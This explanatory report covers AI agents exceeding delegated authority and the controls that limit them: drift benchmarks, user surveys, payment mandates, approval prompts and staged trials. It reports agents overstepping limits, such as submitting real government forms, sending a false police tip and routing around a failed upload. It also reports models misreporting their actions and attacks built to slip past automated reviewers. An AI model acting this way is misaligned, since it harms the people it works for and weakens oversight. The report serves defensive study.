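It is sometimes debatable whether an agent has exceeded its authority. In one task, the principal asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human checker considered this overreach, but Claude Opus 5.5 treated the extra details as useful context. Reasonable assistants might disagree in the same way, so some cases will remain a matter of opinion until the principal says more exactly what she wants.

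### Drift over many steps

An agent can also exceed its authority gradually, through steps that each look helpful. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email from a contact record might search the customer database for background and then look through a manager's mailbox for more. Cao, Zeng and colleagues call this authorisation drift (*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, 2026). Their benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut but no attacker. They tested 13 models in a total of 25,207 runs.

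They define an agent's authority by limits on its data, its tools, the scope of its task and how long it may continue. The table gives an invented example of drift past each limit and the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted that way. One run can include several kinds of drift.

| Limit | Example of drift | When it is most common | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads staff salaries while checking one cleaning bill | Early to middle of the run | 45.2% |
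| Time | Keeps monitoring the cleaner's emails after the renewal | Second half | 15.3% |
| Tools | Uses the payment service when asked only for a summary | Near the end | 14.3% |
| Scope | Renegotiates the window-cleaning contract as well | Second half | 12.8% |

The six models that completed at least 90% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five from Alibaba's Qwen family, drifted in 43–61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of its runs, but did so without drifting in only 39.9%. The models that drifted most did so in roughly five of every six attempts at any task where they drifted at all.

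These rates are much higher than AuthorizationBench's, partly because Cao and colleagues counted breaches of unstated professional norms, such as reading more data than the task needed, even if nobody had forbidden it. They also kept a task only if two trial models drifted in at least two of their eight combined attempts. As might be expected from that selection, one of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest drift rate in the main results. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say that it does not estimate how common drift is in ordinary use.

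Some of the tasks were not fair tests. A human reviewer checked 20 of them and judged the permitted route feasible in only 14. But at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without drift, so most of the overreach was avoidable.

Cao and colleagues conclude that more capable models drift more. That pattern held across their 13 models mainly because the weak ones did so little. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 2.9% of runs but completed just 26.9%. Among the six strongest models, completion rates were almost identical while drift varied widely. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overreach across their 24 combinations. Skill at the task gives an agent more chances to overreach, but neither study shows that more skill makes an already competent agent more likely to overreach.

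The same problem affects attempts to reduce drift by changing the harness. One change, which made the model plan before acting, cut the share of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's runs that drifted from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. A firm that compares agents only on overreach may choose one that does very little.

### What users report

Users' complaints can reveal kinds of overreach that researchers did not think to include in benchmarks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026), a study led from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. A language model found 6,623 instances of failure, which the team sorted into 23 categories in seven groups.

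| Group | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Stopping too early, running on or wasting resources | 29.0% |
| Ignoring instructions or departing from a plan | 26.8% |
| Misreporting actions, tools or sources | 17.3% |
| Exceeding or misjudging authority | 15.7% |
| Flattery, overconfidence and similar | 6.8% |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% |
| Passing a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% |

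Within the 15.7%, the most common complaints were that an agent had worked outside the task (7.5% of all failures) or had taken a serious action without asking (4.2%). The group also includes unnecessary requests for permission (1.2%). Overreach appears elsewhere in the table too: the deletion of Yue's emails would fit the second row, since her agent ignored an explicit instruction.

These are shares of complaints, so they do not measure how often agents fail. Most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models at home, and people write about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues checked this by surveying 73 experienced users, each of whom read descriptions of five kinds of failure. The share of users who had experienced each kind was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

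The survey also suggests why serious overreach may go unreported. Participants rated the most severe failures, such as getting around security controls and taking serious actions without asking, as the hardest to notice. Only five of the 17 people asked had seen an agent get around a security control. This may be rare, or it may happen where users don't look. A firm that hears no complaints about its agent therefore has little evidence that the agent keeps within its authority.

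Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest tighter permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to suggest better instructions and more checking of the agent's work. Better instructions are easy to add and may well reduce overreach, but Yue's instructions were already clear.

### What the laboratories found

AI companies can test unreleased models and read full records of what their agents did. In the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the model went ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did, which would make its overreach harder to catch.

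Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The two are closely related, because an unauthorised action can be a way of not giving up. When an agent can't log in to a supplier's website, the owner wants it to try again but not to borrow a colleague's password.

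OpenAI had already met this problem in a model designed to work for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared during limited use by OpenAI's own staff. Earlier tests had not revealed them, much as Yue's toy inbox had not revealed the problem with compaction. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole runs.

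Newer models are not necessarily worse. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which came before the shelved model, stays within its authority better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the lowest rate in AuthorizationBench. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A model that improves on one kind of overreach may not improve on another, so a firm should test again when its provider changes the model.

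On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted without authorisation on outside systems, mostly during tests. These systems included websites run by federal, state and local government. The models had submitted forms that they shouldn't have and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

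According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence. In one test, a research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An agent told to prepare a payment but not send it could make the same mistake and send the payment.

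Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been told to try out example actions on randomly chosen web pages without logging in or sharing personal information. The instructions did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and did not mean to deceive anyone. A person given the same instructions would have known not to invent a witness, so listing forbidden actions works less well than stating what an agent may do.

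More serious cases have come from permissive tests of hacking ability. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). Agents in such tests have tools and goals that a bookkeeping agent would not have, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an office agent would exceed its authority.

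Anthropic has since cut off or restricted internet access in its tests and built software to detect and block such behaviour, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic found the cases in a review of past test records that it began in July. The police received the false tip on 18 July and flagged it as spam, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice even with complete records, so the owner of a small practice who reads only her agent's closing message could easily miss an unauthorised email.

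## Permission limits and approval prompts

Summer Yue's agent had an instruction to wait for her approval, but its login still allowed it to delete her mail. An instruction is text that the model reads, so the model can misread it, lose it or reason its way to not following it. Software outside the model enforces a permission limit.

If the owner of the architecture practice writes "never pay more than $500" in her agent's instructions, the limit depends on the model following it at each payment. If she sets the same limit in her payment service, the service will reject a request for $4,800 no matter how many times the model submits it. The limit also holds when a forged invoice contains hidden instructions, because those can change the model's output but not the payment service's settings. However, the agent must not be able to edit its own limits.

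A permission limit restricts what an agent can do but doesn't define its task. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were allowed to use but did more than they were asked to do.

### One payment through the check

Suppose an agent is about to pay a carpet cleaner's $480 bill. It produces a tool call that specifies the payee, the bank account, the amount and the bill. Before the call reaches the bank, software checks it against the owner's rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a usual order in which the software first applies the rules that refuse actions, then the rules that allow them, and a person decides on any action that neither set covers.

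The owner might refuse any payment that exceeds $2,000 or goes to an account not on her list. She might allow payments of up to $500 that match an unpaid bill in the ledger, and ask to see any other payment.

| The agent's request | What the software does |
|---|---|
| $480 to the carpet cleaner, matching an unpaid bill | Pays it without a prompt |
| $1,150 to the cleaning company, matching an unpaid bill | Asks the owner, because the amount is above $500 |
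| $4,800 to the carpet cleaner | Refuses, because the amount is above $2,000 |
| $480 to an unlisted account, matching an unpaid bill | Refuses, because the account is not on the list |

The last case depends on the order in which the software applies the rules. If it applied the allow rule first, it would pay the unlisted account, because the amount is under $500 and matches a bill.

Payee and amount are easy to check because software can compare them exactly, but purpose is harder. Matching a payment to an unpaid bill is a reasonable substitute, but if the agent misread the bill when entering it in the ledger, the payment will be wrong and still match. The check works better when the expected amount comes from a source other than the agent's ledger entry, such as the signed contract or a person who has seen the invoice.

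Agents sometimes look for another way to do a task when somebody denies them permission. That is helpful if the agent asks the owner what to do. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's coding agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. The practice's rules therefore have to cover every tool that can move money, including a browser logged in to the bank.

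### What each limit leaves open

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Sending, deleting or paying through that account | Reading private records and passing them on with another tool |
| Allow, ask and never rules | Any kind of action marked "never" | Any action that a person approves out of habit under "ask" |
| Spending cap on each payment | One large payment | Many small payments, and promises made by email |
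| Payee list | Payments to strangers | A wrong amount to a listed payee, or new bank details from a fraudster |
| Single-purpose card | Spending elsewhere or above the card's limit | The wrong item from the right shop |
| Expiry date | Use of an old permission after the job is over | Anything before the deadline |
| Second approver | A mistake by one careless person | A mistake that both people miss because both read only the agent's summary |

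"Allow", "ask" and "never" rules work only if the software classifies each tool correctly. A rule against deletion won't stop a tool called "tidy" from deleting files if the software hasn't classified it as a tool that deletes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort 120 tools by their likely consequences, based on their names and descriptions. Under simulated "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and it stopped 4% that it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous tools, so an ordinary set would probably cause fewer errors. A small firm with a dozen tools can label them by hand.

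A single-purpose card combines several limits. The practice might issue one that works only at its stationer, for up to $200, until Friday. According to *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026), the payments processor FIS Global in October began recommending virtual cards of this kind for agents.

Expiry matters because permissions last longer than the tasks they were granted for. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel points out that a shopping app may hold an access token, a digital pass to the user's account, that the user approved weeks earlier. The token still lets the agent check out, even if today's instruction is only to search.

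Requiring a second approver helps only if software enforces the rule, because an agent with wide access may otherwise bypass it, as Amazon's Kiro agent did. The second approver should also check the original invoice.

### Why a cap needs a running total

A cap of $500 per payment does not stop an agent from making ten payments of $490, which total $4,900, because each one is within the limit. Even without an attack, an agent might repeat a payment because it misread a confirmation as an error, or split a refused $4,800 payment into ten payments of $480.

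A total cap closes this gap. The software keeps a running total and allows a payment only if:

total already spent + new payment ≤ total cap

With a total cap of $1,000, the first two payments of $490 bring the total to $980. A third would raise the total to $1,470, so the software blocks it. The most the practice can lose this way falls from $4,900 to $980.

The overall spending cap has to cover everything the agent can spend. If the agent holds three cards with a $1,000 cap on each, the real cap is $3,000. Separate caps for each payee create the same problem, because every new payee raises the total. The payments firm Dakota therefore requires an overall cap before a customer can add a payee to an agent's list. The reset date also matters, because an agent with a monthly cap of $1,000 can spend $1,000 on the last day of one month and another $1,000 the next day.

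### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The practice can enforce these limits in its own accounts, but a shop can't tell what the owner allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the limits in a signed document, called a mandate, that the shop and the payment companies can check. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is continuing work on the core specification.

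AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it relies on digital signatures that reveal tampering. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. If the principal is present, she sees the final basket and approves both mandates. If she won't be present, she signs "open" mandates beforehand that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase.

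Suppose the owner wants the agent to buy printer paper for up to $60 while she visits a building site. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. A screen that runs on ordinary software, with no language model behind it, shows her the limits and collects her approval. The mandates include a key that ties them to this agent.
2. The agent finds paper for $48, and the shop sends it a signed description of the basket.
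3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket. Each contains a code calculated from the shop's description, so the code no longer matches if anyone changes the price or the item.
4. The company that holds her card details compares the payment with her limits. If it passes, the company releases a payment credential.
5. The shop checks the basket against the Checkout Mandate and completes the sale.

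All these checks must run in ordinary code, even when a company uses an AI agent elsewhere in the sale. The specification also recommends that open mandates last only as long as the agent needs to finish the job.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that an open mandate can contain. For the cleaning contract, the owner might allow one payee, up to $1,150 per payment, once a month, no more than twelve times, with a total budget of $13,800. To enforce the budget, a company has to keep the running total described above and refuse any payment that would push it over the maximum.

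Mandates still have several weaknesses. The agent writes the mandate from the owner's request, so a misunderstanding can end up in the signed limits unless she notices it on the screen. The draft specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on each payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. If one company wrote a $500 cap as 50,000 cents and another read that number as dollars, the cap would become $50,000. Mandates also protect the owner only at shops that require them, because an agent logged in to her account at any other shop can still use the normal checkout.

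### Card networks and Walmart

The card networks have begun to set similar conditions. Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to a legal alert on Mondaq, a company offering agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. According to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, cardholders must also acknowledge their responsibility, and order confirmations must be kept for 120 days.

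FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* notes that Mastercard, by contrast, sets out its requirements for agents in separate product programmes and doesn't mention agents in its public processing rules. One of these programmes, Verifiable Intent, dates from March and links a customer's identity, instructions and resulting purchase in a single tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Mastercard also has a programme for automated business payments in which software enforces an organisation's spending limits.

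On 21 October, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, a feature that applies the limits at the retailer, and planned to launch it within a month. Customers register each agent as a separate profile in their Walmart account. They can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

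CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that an agent shopping at Walmart never sees the customer's card number, and that the customer can review the agent's purchases separately from her own and revoke its access. Walmart's returns policy still applies if the agent orders the wrong thing, according to iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*. It is unclear from the launch coverage whether a $200 limit applies to each order or to a running total, so a customer who chooses that limit should check.

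### Records do not settle who pays

Most of these systems are meant to provide good evidence if something goes wrong. Luitel argues in Fortune that accurate records may still not answer the question in dispute. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are correct, but nothing links the charge to the task the user set.

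Luitel wants a verifiable link between the user, the agent and the task, with each action checked against the task's limits before the agent takes it. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep records of what they do, but it would not expressly require companies to connect their records.

AP2 would prevent the shirt order at any shop that followed it, because the shop must receive a valid Checkout Mandate before completing a sale. The criticism is stronger when the agent stays within the stated limits. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting all the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The record would show that the agent followed the instructions, but the user would say that any traveller expects to catch the second flight.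 The alert concludes that the law does not settle such disputes between users and agent providers, so courts would have to decide them case by case.

Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* points out that a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single payment. The law firm suggests that UK regulators might ask what authority the user gave at the start, and then whether each payment fell within it.

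AP2 explains how mandates and receipts can serve as evidence but does not cover how disputes are resolved. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, says liability remains largely unresolved for anything beyond straightforward fraud. So even with a full record, the owner needs a rule or contract that specifies who bears the cost.

### An experiment on three ways of approving

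Permission limits leave some actions for a person to decide. In August 2026, Yan tested how well people without a software background make those decisions. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and travel planning. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

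Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied each action themselves. In the second, a language model reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight go ahead and sent ten to the participant. In the third, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including the amount or recipient.

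| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group. People felt equally in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how well someone is protected.

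The rules protected people poorly because most of them only triggered a request for approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions, and 148 went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Some people may have chosen "ask" because a category mixed useful and unwanted actions. A rule against all spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride they needed. But both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, so keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

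It is less clear why this group approved so much. They saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask", so their 66.8% approval rate is not directly comparable with the other groups' rates. But this selection can't explain the whole difference, because even if every automatic block is counted as a refusal, 60% of the overreach still went ahead, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already been careful, but the experiment did not test this.

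In the group with the model reviewer, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, but people still approved 46% of them when prompted. If the software had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all the overreach, along with three of the 11 necessary actions.

### How much the experiment can show

The participants were paid for a session of about 11 minutes, and nothing real was at stake. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, or less careful after months of prompts. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the effect of writing one's own rules can't be separated from the other differences. Narrower rules, such as "allow messages to people I've written to before", might have worked better than four broad categories.

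Recruitment was not fully random either, because Yan added participants to the group with rules after the others had finished. The result was similar among the 94 people originally assigned at random, with 25.0 points less overreach blocked, although only 16 of them had set rules.

"Overreach" here also means anything beyond the original request, and some of it may have been welcome. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. With that call excluded, people who set rules still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% for people asked to approve every action. In both groups, approval extended the agent's authority, so the experiment measures how readily people agree to extra actions, not how often those actions harm them.

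### How often people accept prompts

Figures from real use are consistent with this. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August figures. Most prompts concern harmless commands that users should usually approve, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. A better test is whether users notice the rare dangerous command.

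Anthropic had a research vendor run that test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results while arguing for automated review. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. A computer command is also harder to judge than a request to pay a carpet cleaner $4,800. Even so, the fall during long sessions should worry any firm that plans to rely on dozens of approval prompts a day.

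People also respond to prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which also involved the first problem, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Repeated approval is poor evidence of trust. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, people may keep approving because they are tired or have a deadline. A system that learns from past approvals could wrongly count these approvals as a wish to give the agent more freedom.

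Fewer and more substantial prompts may get more attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they spot a danger, but they do seem to read it. Another way to reduce prompts is to let the agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little harm, and require approval only for actions outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. An office agent can draft emails or test a spreadsheet in a sandbox, but a payment to a supplier always takes effect outside it.

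### Letting another model review the action

AI companies increasingly use a second model to review actions in the user's place. In Claude Code's "auto mode", fixed rules apply first, and a reviewing model judges most of the riskier actions that remain. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to the user.

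In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. An earlier version of the reviewer did less well on real cases, missing 17% of the 52 actions Anthropic collected in which its agent had gone too far during employees' work. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The same version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

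In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some work as permission for a destructive step the user never mentioned. A request from the practice's owner as vague as "sort out the cleaning contract" could lead to a similar error.

OpenAI reports similar results for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, a person would have been prompted about the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

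The OpenAI reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent did too much, and 99.3% of hijacking attempts of three kinds. But testers also found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues say they do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. The reviewer also doesn't monitor what happens inside the sandbox.

Tests against attackers can make automated review look more effective than it is. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models succeeded with auto mode on. But the average success rate against its latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Apollo Research ran a separate, more informative test, using attacks designed to get past the reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

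These results all come from coding, and most come from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic nevertheless said in October that it would make auto mode the default in most of its apps for individual and team subscribers. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to important computer systems.

An automated reviewer would help the practice most with emails and file changes, where no numerical limit defines what the agent may do. For payments, exact limits on the payee, the amount and the monthly total are more dependable, because software can apply them without judging what the owner meant. The owner would then see only a few prompts a week, and each should show her the original invoice beside the amount the agent proposes to pay.

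## Staged trials: deciding when to widen an agent's authority

The owner of the architecture practice can raise her agent's payment limit from $500 to $5,000 in a few seconds, but knowing whether the agent's record justifies the higher limit is harder. Under staged authorisation, she widens the agent's authority in steps, each of which depends on measured results from the one before. She writes down beforehand what evidence would justify the next step and what event would reverse it, so that one good week doesn't tempt her to skip ahead.

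### Five stages for the cleaning contract

The table sets out one possible sequence. The numbers are examples, and a firm with more at stake should ask for more.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to advance | What moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Works on a copy of the mailbox, with invented suppliers and a payment service that moves no money | 60 different scenarios without an unauthorised action | Any unauthorised action restarts the count with new scenarios |
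| Read-only work beside a person | Reads the real mail, ledger and contract while the office manager does the same job | 30 reports containing every date, sum and clause that the manager found | A missed notice period, or private information passed to another tool |
| Drafts | Prepares emails, invitations and payments for a person to send | 50 drafts in a row with no correction to a recipient, date, amount or promise | A draft that accepts terms or reveals the owner's highest price |
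| Approved actions | Sends, books or pays after the owner agrees | 100 actions that a later check finds correct, and an owner who catches 14 of 20 planted errors | Any action without approval, or an email to the wrong person |
| Small reversible actions alone | Books internal meetings, files messages and orders returnable supplies, up to $50 an order and $200 a month | A clean weekly sample, to keep this authority | An attempt to get round a limit, or a new model |

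The simulation should include problems the owner hopes never to face, such as last year's renewal thread sitting beside this year's, a forged invoice with new bank details, or an afternoon when the accounting service is down. The mailbox should also be large enough to overflow the model's context window, unlike Summer Yue's test inbox, which was apparently too small. If the agent fails a scenario, the owner changes its instructions or limits and tests it on new scenarios, because an agent tuned to pass the old ones may still fail others.

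During the read-only stage, the agent's login should allow reading only. The office manager should write down her own answers before she sees the agent's. If she reads the agent's report first, she will probably check the clauses it mentions and overlook any it left out.

Once the agent starts drafting, the owner should count a draft as a failure only if they corrected a real mistake, such as changing $1,200 to $1,150, rather than a matter of taste, such as changing "Hi" to "Dear".

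The approval stage tests the owner as well as the agent. The office manager can plant fake approval requests, such as a $4,800 payment for a $480 bill, using software that discards these payments even if the owner approves them. The share of planted errors the owner catches shows how much protection her approval gives, though 20 planted errors give only a rough estimate. Somebody also has to compare the real actions she approved with the original invoices afterwards to find any errors she missed.

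Different jobs can be at different stages. The agent might book internal meetings on its own while it is still only drafting offers to the cleaning company. Some jobs should never reach the last stage. Accepting a contract or paying a new supplier is neither small nor easy to reverse, so someone at the practice should still have to approve each one.

Moving an agent back to an earlier stage should take much less evidence than moving it forward. If an agent failed only once in 1,000 actions on average, the chance of a failure in its first 20 would be about 2%, so a failure that early is good evidence that the true rate is higher. The agent should then return to the latest stage at which the same mistake would have done no damage. An agent that emailed the wrong person, for example, should return to the drafting stage.

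### When review is worth its cost

A person's review of an action pays for itself when:

error rate × loss from an error × share of errors caught > cost of review

Suppose the agent makes an error in 2% of actions, the owner catches 70% of errors, and each review takes a minute of her time, worth $1. If an error would cost $20, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $20, or $0.28, which is less than the $1 it costs. If an error would cost $20,000, a review saves an average of $280. Reviews break even when an error would cost about $71.

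The loss in this formula is what the practice would lose after any refund. Paying $4,800 on a $480 bill costs $4,320 if the carpet cleaner keeps the overpayment. If nine cleaners in ten would return it, the average loss is $432 and the review is worth about $6, still well above its cost. Reading the cleaning contract takes longer, perhaps an hour at $60. But if missing a renewal clause would commit the practice to another $13,800, reading the contract saves $193 on average.

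Whether a review is worth its cost depends heavily on how carefully the owner reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, people who had already seen 50 or more approval prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If the owner caught 5% of errors, a $1 review would pay for itself only for losses above $1,000. A firm with tired reviewers therefore gains more from improving the reviews, or replacing them with a software check, than from adding prompts.

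Besides taking the reviewer's time, review can cost money by causing delays. If the cleaning company offers 2% off a $1,150 bill for prompt payment and the owner approves it too late, the practice loses the $23 discount. But she may be able to check small orders in batches. Comparing a month of them with the card statement takes a few minutes and can catch most errors while the shop still accepts returns.

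Because the formula uses averages, it doesn't suit losses that could close the firm. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $30,000 costs $30 on average, but a practice with $30,000 in the bank should not treat it as a $30 loss. A spending cap protects better against such losses because it works even when the reviewer is careless.

### How many clean trials are enough

The owner doesn't know her agent's true error rate, and a short run of successes says little about it. If an agent fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean trial leaves open at 95% confidence:

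p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The last column of the next table shows the result of the review formula for each of these rates, assuming a review costs $1 and catches 70% of errors.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Loss below which a $1 review doesn't pay |
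|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | $15 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $48 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $144 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,431 |

This is the basis for the $50 limit on unsupervised orders. A hundred correct actions support a limit of about $50, and 300 would support one nearer $150. The 100 actions have to resemble the ones the agent will take alone, because booking 100 meetings correctly is no evidence that it can order stationery correctly.

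Rare tasks don't come up often enough to provide the trials needed. If the practice pays 40 bills a month, 300 error-free payments take seven and a half months and 3,000 take more than six years. The practice signs only one cleaning contract a year, and by the same formula, the owner would need about 480 flawless renewals before it made sense to skip an hour's reading of a $13,800 contract.

Simulation can produce many trials quickly, but repeating a task provides less evidence than trying a new one. Suppose the agent runs 30 scenarios ten times each and never fails. If it handles each scenario the same way every time, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results, and its failure rate on new scenarios could still be 9.5%. An office that wants 300 useful trials has to write close to 300 different scenarios.

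Requiring zero failures can also reject good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The owner could allow one failure, but she would then need about 473 trials to show the same 1% limit. She should choose between these rules before the trial starts, because extending a trial after a failure until the figures look better invalidates the result.

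The same arithmetic applies in other industries on a larger scale. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so aircraft designers also use backup systems and analyze how each part can fail. Spending caps and payee lists play a similar role for an office agent.

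### Reliability thresholds before wider use

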